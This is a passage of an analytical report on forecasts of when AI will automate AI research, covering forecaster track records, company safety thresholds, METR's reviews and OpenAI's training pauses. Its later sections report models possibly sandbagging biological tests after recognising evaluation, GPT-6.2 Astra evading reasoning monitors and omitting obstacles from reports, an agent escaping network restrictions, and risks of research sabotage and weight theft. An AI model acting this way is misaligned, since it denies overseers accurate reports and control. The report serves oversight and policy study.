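| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
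| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | November 2026 |
| Clark | Frontier model able to train its successor without human researchers | 30% by end of 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | None stated | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, reported by Help Net Security | Automated AI researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 | A target | September 2026 |
| Christiano, quoted by Zvi | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown | November 2026 |
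| Hinton, Bengio and colleagues | AI that automates months-long research projects | Possible by mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolations hold | September 2026 |
| Patel, quoted by The Long Game | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated | Late 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
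| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Ord, reported by *Monday AI Radar 18* | AGI | 80% range of 3 to 100 years | None stated | 2026 |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence | No date; not through large language models | – | September 2026 |

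Clark's dates differ from the expert panel's partly because they define the milestone differently. A model could train its successor in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant for years, so both forecasts could be right. The forecasts from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project could also both be right, because a supervised AI researcher could help a great deal without replacing anyone.

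Part of the remaining gap exists because the forecasts assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project and Christiano describe what happens if nobody slows development down. The panel and Metaculus ask what will actually happen, so respondents should allow for regulation, pauses and wars. Someone who expected governments to step in could accept the project's 2027 date and still give Metaculus a much later one.

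But definitions and conditions can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that an AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That standard is at least close to the panel's, but the panel's median is more than two decades later. The panel answered before METR's report, which may account for some of the difference. In April, though, the project's own medians for a much easier milestone were already in 2028 and 2030. The two groups disagree about how quickly an AI that is good at AI research would become good at everything else, and public evidence on that is still poor.

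Thezvi and the AI Futures Project forecast the same milestone in the same month, so their disagreement is easier to identify. They differ over how much weight to give METR's estimate and the projections from it. Naam's disagreement is more basic. He questions whether tests are a good enough guide to real research. His criticism applies most directly to the time-horizon method, which the project now trusts less than it did. It applies less to the productivity gain, though that depends on staff opinions that may be just as unreliable.

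Mother Jones contrasts METR's finding with OpenAI's report from later in November, in which OpenAI's models had improved only slightly faster than before. OpenAI's rate is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier. If that rate is typical of the leading companies, Anthropic's figure is an outlier and the project's August dates were more accurate. If Anthropic is further along than the others, the November dates could still be right even if OpenAI's research speeds up slowly, because they depend on when the first company gets there.

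## Why institutions may expect it later than it comes

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when an AI system will design its successor, but many forecasts of test scores, revenue and the speed of research can now be compared with what happened. Those comparisons give some idea of whether forecasters tend to expect progress later than it comes, and which forecasters do.

### How past forecasts turned out

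Participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risks also forecast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have since resolved. Language models did much better than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters, who earned that name by forecasting other subjects, underestimated AI progress the most.

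The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel of experts has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 it forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

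This apparent four years of progress in a few weeks comes from a very small test. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts were too pessimistic, but by much less than the dates suggest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and later rose to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

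People who follow AI more closely have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey whose respondents expected AI to match humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. In 2026, specialists' forecasts have mostly been too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits Cotra's January forecast, which gave an 80% chance that the 50% time horizon would be no more than 40 hours at the end of the year. METR's new tests put GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about that level.

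| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, late 2025: best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Cotra, January 2026: 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours for a September model, on different tasks |
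| Greenblatt: speed-up from AI in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, if METR is right |
| Specialist survey: best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened by the end of 2025. If a quantity had moved half as far as predicted, they scored its pace as 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted, and in July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

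The 2025 figure rises from 65% to 75% if the forecasters give equal weight to each prediction instead of each category of predictions. The time horizon is awkward to grade because the project originally published a graph with an error in it. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the mistaken curve and 104% of the pace on a corrected one. To their credit, the forecasters published all this, but they were grading their own predictions.

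Even a large error in pace has a limited effect on the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in chips and staff also slows. At 75%, without that slower growth, the range is August 2027 to December 2028. The project had always described the scenario as faster than it expected, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't show that the forecasters' own medians were too early.

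Famous people's predictions have done worse. By early September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site tracks the most prominent predictions, so we can't infer much from it about forecasters in general.

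Surveys of AI researchers have moved the other way, toward earlier dates. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its survey of the previous year. Such a large shift in one year suggests that researchers now think their earlier answers were too late. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns of huge framing effects in the 2023 survey. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, their median answer was 2116. If machines can outperform people at every task by 2047, it should not take another 69 years before they can automate every job, so neither date looks like a settled belief.

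The median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was about 2031 in early 2025, but in July 2026 it was October 2032. This delay is small compared with how far the forecast had moved since 2020, when it was decades later, but it shows that forecasters can also correct dates that were too early.

Broad panels have thus tended to underestimate AI's test scores, while public figures have expected AI to replace workers too soon. The first error matters more here because a company could use AI to design a successor without waiting for anybody else, whereas hospitals and employers have to change before AI replaces radiologists. Test scores are still a poor substitute for evidence about research judgment, and no long-range forecast of automated AI research has reached its target date.

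Collective forecasts still have value despite these errors. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. But forecasters improve by seeing how earlier forecasts turned out, and they have no earlier case of AI automating its own research to learn from.

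### Stronger models than the public can see

People outside an AI company see a model only when the company releases it, and by then the company's staff may have been using a better one for months. Suppose a company improves its models by 13.6 points a year on a capability index, roughly Anthropic's old pace, and releases each one four months after finishing it. Outsiders are then about 4.5 points behind. If the pace rises to 26 points a year, the gap grows to almost nine points even though the delay is the same, and outsiders see no sign of the change for the first four months.

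Something like this happened in 2026. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration METR found were still unreleased in November, so outsiders could see only Mythos Preview's apparent one-off jump. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with far more compute than outsiders can use, so their staff can do more even with a publicly available model.

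In the statement ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish acknowledges that policy makers and other outsiders struggle to judge how fast progress is accelerating, because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. METR's access was meant to help with this, and partly did. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a government department that reads METR's conclusion can't check how much it depends on one interpretation of one dataset. Officials who have to defend a budget would reasonably give such a report less weight than one they could examine.

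Secrecy makes people expect AI too late only when the hidden evidence points to faster progress than the public evidence does. A company can also hide signs of slower progress, such as failed training runs or a model that does well on tests but disappoints its own researchers. According to METR, Anthropic's hidden evidence did point to faster progress. OpenAI's November data showed only a small increase in pace, so someone relying on public models would not have been far wrong about OpenAI.

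Zvi thinks outsiders had less excuse than this suggests. People inside the companies had been warning for some time that they expected fast progress, and he was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders heard those warnings but had little way to tell whether they were informed or just salesmanship.

### Growth that doubles

Exponential growth is hard to judge by eye. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series of numbers and graphs by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither having exponential growth explained to them beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their answers. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that giving people more data points did not help either.

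In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States and found that people perceived the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. This time, instructions helped. Participants who were told how to avoid the mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more.

METR measured an AI time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose it doubles every four months, reaching 24 hours in June, 96 hours in February 2027 and 768 hours in February 2028. Someone making this mistake would see the rise from 12 to 24 hours, expect another 12 hours every four months, and predict 48 hours for February 2027 and 84 hours for February 2028. That intuitive forecast would be too low by half for the first date and by almost nine-tenths for the second.

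But professional forecasters understand exponential growth, and their near-term errors seem to come from extrapolating at an out-of-date rate. The panel's median expert predicted a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one about every seven months, which is the rate METR had published in 2025. Cotra did much the same in January. According to Planned Obsolescence, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster.

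The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain this way. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, and the forecast allows as much as four years for them. Even a straight line through the experts' 2026 figures would reach eight hours around September 2028. Superforecasters chose 2028, while the public chose 2037. The experts' shorter and longer forecasts are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert held both views. Some may also have expected a shortage of chips or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks.

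The forecast may already have come true. METR reported a 50% horizon of one working week for the newest models. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, these models have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. This isn't certain, because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones, but if it's right, a forecast made only months earlier was off by three or four years.

Correcting for the bias can lead forecasters to overestimate growth instead. Epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, and anyone who had continued the doubling of March 2020 for a year would have predicted more infections than there are people. AI progress needs chips, power and new ideas, any of which could run short. Knowing that growth has been exponential helps a forecaster see what the next doubling or two would mean, but not predict how many more there will be.

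### Tests that have run out of room

A saturated benchmark hides progress, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to raise its score. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's capability index, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, raising a model's capability from 130 to 140 lifts its score from 12% to 50%. The same ten-point improvement from 160 to 170 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An official watching only this benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped, even though the models were improving as fast as before.

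Harder tests then replace the old ones, and the best models start again with low scores. Headlines can therefore go from "AI passes the test" to "AI fails the test" even as the models improve.

On METR's chart in February, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that its lower end was no higher than the central estimate for Opus 4.5. A cautious reader might have concluded that nothing had changed. Yet Planned Obsolescence reports that Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Those results are good evidence of improvement, though they don't show how large it was.

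Building replacement tasks is slow and expensive. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox attributes the shortage of long tasks to the growing cost of making and validating them. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of a hundred week-long tasks, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six working years, before testing any models. Estimating how long the tasks take people is cheaper but less reliable. When models that can do such tasks arrive within months of the previous generation, evaluators may still be collecting human results for a level that the best models have already passed.

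Companies also lose internal evidence when their tests saturate. As Anthropic's most concrete tests saturated, the company had to rely more on staff opinions, which outsiders have good reason to distrust.

### Warnings from companies with something to sell

There are strong reasons to discount what AI companies say about their own progress. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write all the code for software engineers within a year. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers that August and found that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks.

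The companies also benefit from impressive claims. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* points out that Anthropic published its June essay days after confidentially filing to sell shares, at a reported valuation of about $965 billion. A company whose AI systems are close to designing their own successors attracts investors, and needing more compute gives it a reason to raise more money. New rules could also burden smaller rivals more than a market leader that helped to write them. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the essay was a genuine call to slow down, and Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because it presented faster coding under human direction as evidence of a system improving itself.

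When Tom's Hardware wrote this in June, nobody had independently audited the essay's figures. Anthropic also did not separate the gains from AI doing research from the gains due to more compute, more data and people's work. Self-reported gains are particularly unreliable. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey said AI made them a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When an Anthropic system card reported a median twofold gain among its heaviest users, a reader in a discussion started by wunan didn't believe it, and cited METR's trial of developers who had misjudged their own speed.

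Discounting of this kind is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up research at some company. If it is, the company has a 90% chance of saying so. If it isn't, the company still has a 60% chance of claiming it is, because it has shares to sell. The announcement should then raise the official's estimate from 20% to 27%. Ignoring the announcement would be a small mistake, but lowering the estimate because of the company's motive would be a larger one, since the announcement is still weak evidence for the claim.

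An independent review is much stronger evidence. Suppose the reviewers have an 80% chance of finding a speed-up if there is one and a 10% chance of wrongly finding one if there isn't. A positive finding would raise the official's estimate from 27% to 75%. METR's report, which confirmed an acceleration from unreleased results, played roughly this role in November.

The wish to impress investors also can't explain why Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. A company may play down its progress to avoid regulation or to keep competitors from learning about it. Readers who assume that every claim is inflated will miss this. OpenAI's modest November figures are also hard to reconcile with that assumption.

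Even the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported may be less absurd than it sounds. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implied a gain of only about 2.6-fold, but Cotra (2026) estimates a much larger one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because growth in training compute drives a large part of progress and has not sped up, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

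Better algorithms also depend on chips for experiments, not just on researchers' labour. If labour and chips matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for doubt about AI's exact share, Cotra puts this speedup at a factor of 4 to 9, rising to about 10 because the easy improvements run out faster. She calls this very uncertain. The Slack poll and the benchmark data may therefore be consistent, and it would be a mistake to reject the poll because its number sounds silly, though Cotra's estimate doesn't validate it.

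METR's confirmation also has limits. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. METR has since tightened its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step back from the work. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time. A more serious weakness is that METR needs Anthropic's permission, whereas the bank examiners Anthropic cites as a model don't need permission from the banks.

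The study also does not confirm the broader warnings, so a reader can accept the doubling and still doubt the 2027 forecasts based on it. Cotra, who finds the report alarming, told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Amodei's forecast about code was wrong about the date and about the industry as a whole, and engineers still have plenty to do. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. An institution that had treated the forecast as pure hype would have been badly prepared for what happened within about 14 months.

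### Three ways of being late

An institution can be unprepared because its best guess of the date is too late, because it treats an early date as impossible, or because its beliefs are accurate but it doesn't act on them. These problems need different remedies. Better data on internal models could correct the best guess, but it wouldn't help an agency that already accepts the evidence and has no staff or legal power to act on it.

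People usually pass on a forecast as a single year, which makes it easy to accidentally treat earlier dates as impossible. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that AI had about a 25% chance of being able to largely automate AI research within four years, and about a 50% chance within eight. A briefing note that summarised this as "eight years away" would get the median right but leave out the one-in-four chance within four years, which matters most for planning. The expert panel's AGI forecast likewise has a median of 2050 but a 25% chance by 2039, or about 20% after allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

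A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. An institution that plans only for the median ignores the minority of experts who expect much faster progress, some of whom may know something the others don't.

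The chance of an early arrival can matter more for planning than the median forecast. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will have an AI that designs its own successors within two years, and a 50% chance within ten. The regulator could spend $50 million over those two years to hire technical staff and prepare emergency procedures. If the system arrives, being unprepared would add $1 billion to the harm.

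The expected benefit of preparing is 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the cost. If the preparations work only half the time, the expected benefit is $100 million, still twice the cost. The regulator should go ahead as long as it thinks the chance of arrival within two years is above 5%, or above 10% if the preparations work half the time. Moving the median from ten years to thirty would not change this calculation if the chance of arrival within two years stayed at 20%.

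The regulator might prefer to wait for clearer evidence. Because preparing takes two years, waiting is sensible only if that evidence will arrive at least two years before the system does. That is a risky assumption, since internal models are months ahead of public ones and key data is redacted. Aiming to be ready on the median date leaves a 50% chance of being too late.

A fair objection is that the regulator can't prepare once and stop, because staff leave and procedures go out of date. It might have to spend $25 million every year, or $250 million over ten years. The system has a 50% chance of arriving in that time, so the expected benefit is $500 million if the preparations work, and about equal to the cost if they work half the time. The expected benefit would be larger if the preparations also helped with other AI risks.

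The example also shows when caution about early dates is justified. If the proposed measure cost $500 million, the regulator would need to believe the chance was above 50% to justify it. Halting a whole industry could cost far more. Almost any expense can also look worthwhile if the assumed disaster is large enough, so the regulator has to defend its estimate of the harm as carefully as its estimate of the date. A sceptic who gave loud AI predictions only a one in five chance of being right, in line with the AI Forecast Ledger's record, would still have reason to pay for the staff and the emergency procedures, but not for the $500 million measure.

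## How AI companies decide that the point is near

AI companies are better placed than a regulator to prepare early, because they can test models that nobody outside has seen and can stop a training run within a day. To commit themselves to acting in time, the leading companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. These are levels of ability, defined in advance, that trigger stricter safeguards when a model reaches them.

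A company has to define the capability level that requires safeguards, test each new model, decide whether it has reached that level, and have the safeguards ready by then. All of this takes time, and faster progress leaves less of it. Suppose a company sets a warning level five points below a dangerous one on a capability index, and needs four months to build the safeguards. At Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year, its models would take 4.4 months to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. At 26 points a year they would take 2.3 months, and the safeguards would come almost two months late.

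### Where time gets lost

A company can lose time before it tests anything if it puts off defining what it is testing for. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic set out levels of safeguards and promised to define the fourth by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic still hadn't published the detailed tests that were supposed to warn of the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one contained capability thresholds for that level. But these were high-level descriptions, so outsiders couldn't tell which test results would count as reaching them.

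Karnofsky (2024) defends this kind of vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. The research for a mature system of risk management, like the one in nuclear power, could easily take decades, so he would rather have companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is sensible advice in a field that changes so fast, but the danger is that a company can also revise a threshold because one of its models is about to reach it.

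Testing also causes delays, because a test that models already max out can't show whether a model is just below a threshold or well past it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the newer model held back on some of the biological tests. If he is right, a model might score low only because it noticed the test.

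When the results are unclear, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 when it assessed Astra's hacking abilities. Under its policy, as set out in September, a model gets the highest rating, Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do either, but it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. It tightened its controls immediately and confirmed the rating in September.

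The same rule would have made a difference at Anthropic that month, when the company privately estimated its speed-up from AI at just under twofold but thought a higher figure plausible. If the threshold is a doubling, a company that acts when it can't rule out having crossed it would have acted in August, while one that waits until it has more likely than not crossed it would not have.

Companies need more time to build safeguards than to promise them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that raising OpenAI's security standards for research required a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays. In mid-August, many training and testing jobs were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to secure systems. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covered. Staff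 also had to be available to respond to alerts, because OpenAI expected its teams to pause the flagged activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three categories of dangerous capability, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could open up new pathways, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

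Anthropic has changed its threshold. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, its two triggers in 2025 were a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and a model that could speed up the scaling of AI too much. Since version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has focused on AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in AI and in other fields. therandomarchivist reports that Anthropic considered this plausible as soon as early 2027. Google DeepMind set its own levels in its Frontier Safety Framework.

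| Company | Lower or only level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Can fully automate an entry-level researcher's job | Can greatly accelerate AI scaling |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Can fully automate AI research, or makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
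| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Under these definitions, companies in the same position would reach different conclusions. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, has arguably reached Google DeepMind's lower level, and perhaps Anthropic's current one, depending on what "substantially" and "dramatically" mean. But it is far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's higher level. It could have passed OpenAI's lower level some time ago, because that level measures how much AI helps individual researchers, and AI speeds them up more than it speeds up the company as a whole.

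Anthropic's new wording, "dramatically accelerate", covers the danger that AI greatly speeds up research while people still do part of it. But Anthropic no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a trigger, which would probably have given an earlier warning. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and engineering by August 2026, and it would have been hard to argue confidently that Claude couldn't do any entry-level job.

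OpenAI's High level requires safeguards before deployment, which is a weakness particularly for self-improvement. That timing makes sense for biological weapons, where the main worry is a malicious customer. But a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, possibly for months before any customer can use it. In practice OpenAI now goes further. For GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability was Critical, it also required safeguards for internal use and paused work that didn't meet them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers.

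### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating it fully. After Anthropic prepared changes to the report, METR updated its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to take them into account, but did not change its verdict.

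METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone, but it had since run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. This is more reassuring about Opus 4.6 than about the procedure, because Anthropic had to decide in February, without the evidence that persuaded METR in May. By May, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

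Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in mid-August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the report. The Trust had not done so when thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* urged it to request one at least the next time.

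METR found on 5 November that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its report, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. Anthropic had finished training at least one more model in those twelve weeks. At 26 points a year, its models would gain about six points in that time, roughly as much as the jump that made Mythos Preview stand out in April.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, went further and concluded from METR's study and Anthropic's policy that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". She did not say that this was METR's position. Her reading is reasonable if a doubling counts as dramatic, but less clear if only the part of the speed-up due to AI counts.

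Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied for the company. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he neither accepted nor disputed that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, and left the question to the company's promised analysis. Outsiders don't yet know whether Anthropic agrees with the METR forecaster who thinks it has crossed its own threshold.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

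On 17 November OpenAI published the system card for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement and that Sol had not. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI had released to customers, though an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

OpenAI tested models in two stages. In the first, they had to find out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed and write small programs that run calculations faster on an OpenAI chip. In the second, they had to speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions. Astra cut the small language model's training time by 43% on average and Sol by 15%, as therandomarchivist reports. That is a large difference between two models that score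 almost the same on OpenAI's capability index.

All these tasks have results that can be checked by a computer or against a known answer, so the tests are weak evidence of research judgment. thezvi doubts that they are adequate by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience using the models. The rating also doesn't mean that Astra can design its successor, an ability that OpenAI defines as Critical.

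OpenAI described two main dangers. A model working as a researcher could corrupt the research that later decisions rely on, for example by changing test results, producing bad training data or misleading staff about an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no harm until OpenAI used the results to build a later model. A model could also obtain passwords or copies of model weights and run without permission.

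InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the ratings. But other findings on the card raise doubts about how well monitoring will work. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The omissions deserve more attention than the rating, because misleading reports are one of the dangers OpenAI had just listed.

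OpenAI released Astra despite the rating. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised it at token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also claimed that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model rated High if the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

### Stopping when competitors don't

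Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy unconditionally committed it to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops. The developer that stopped also loses the revenue and the frontier models it needs for its safety research.

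Anthropic's argument is strong against an open-ended pause but weak against a pause shorter than the company's lead. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its closest rival. If it pauses for two months, it is still ahead, and the world's most advanced model arrives two months later. If it pauses for a year, the rival catches up after four months and leads from then on. The longer pause has still delayed the most advanced model by four months, but the company has lost its lead.

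OpenAI soon showed that a short pause was possible. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. The headline also describes the fear behind Anthropic's argument, that one company will slow down while a rival speeds up. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said OpenAI would keep acting on its own while supporting common industry standards.

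More pauses followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent in training got past its network restrictions. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on the framework.

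These pauses delayed OpenAI's research, so they were more than publicity. But OpenAI said it paused because of security failures, hacking ability and poor alignment, not because a model had become too good at AI research. A gradual speed-up in research has no single moment that gives a company an obvious reason to stop, as a break-in does. The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a month after it had planned to release the model it held back.

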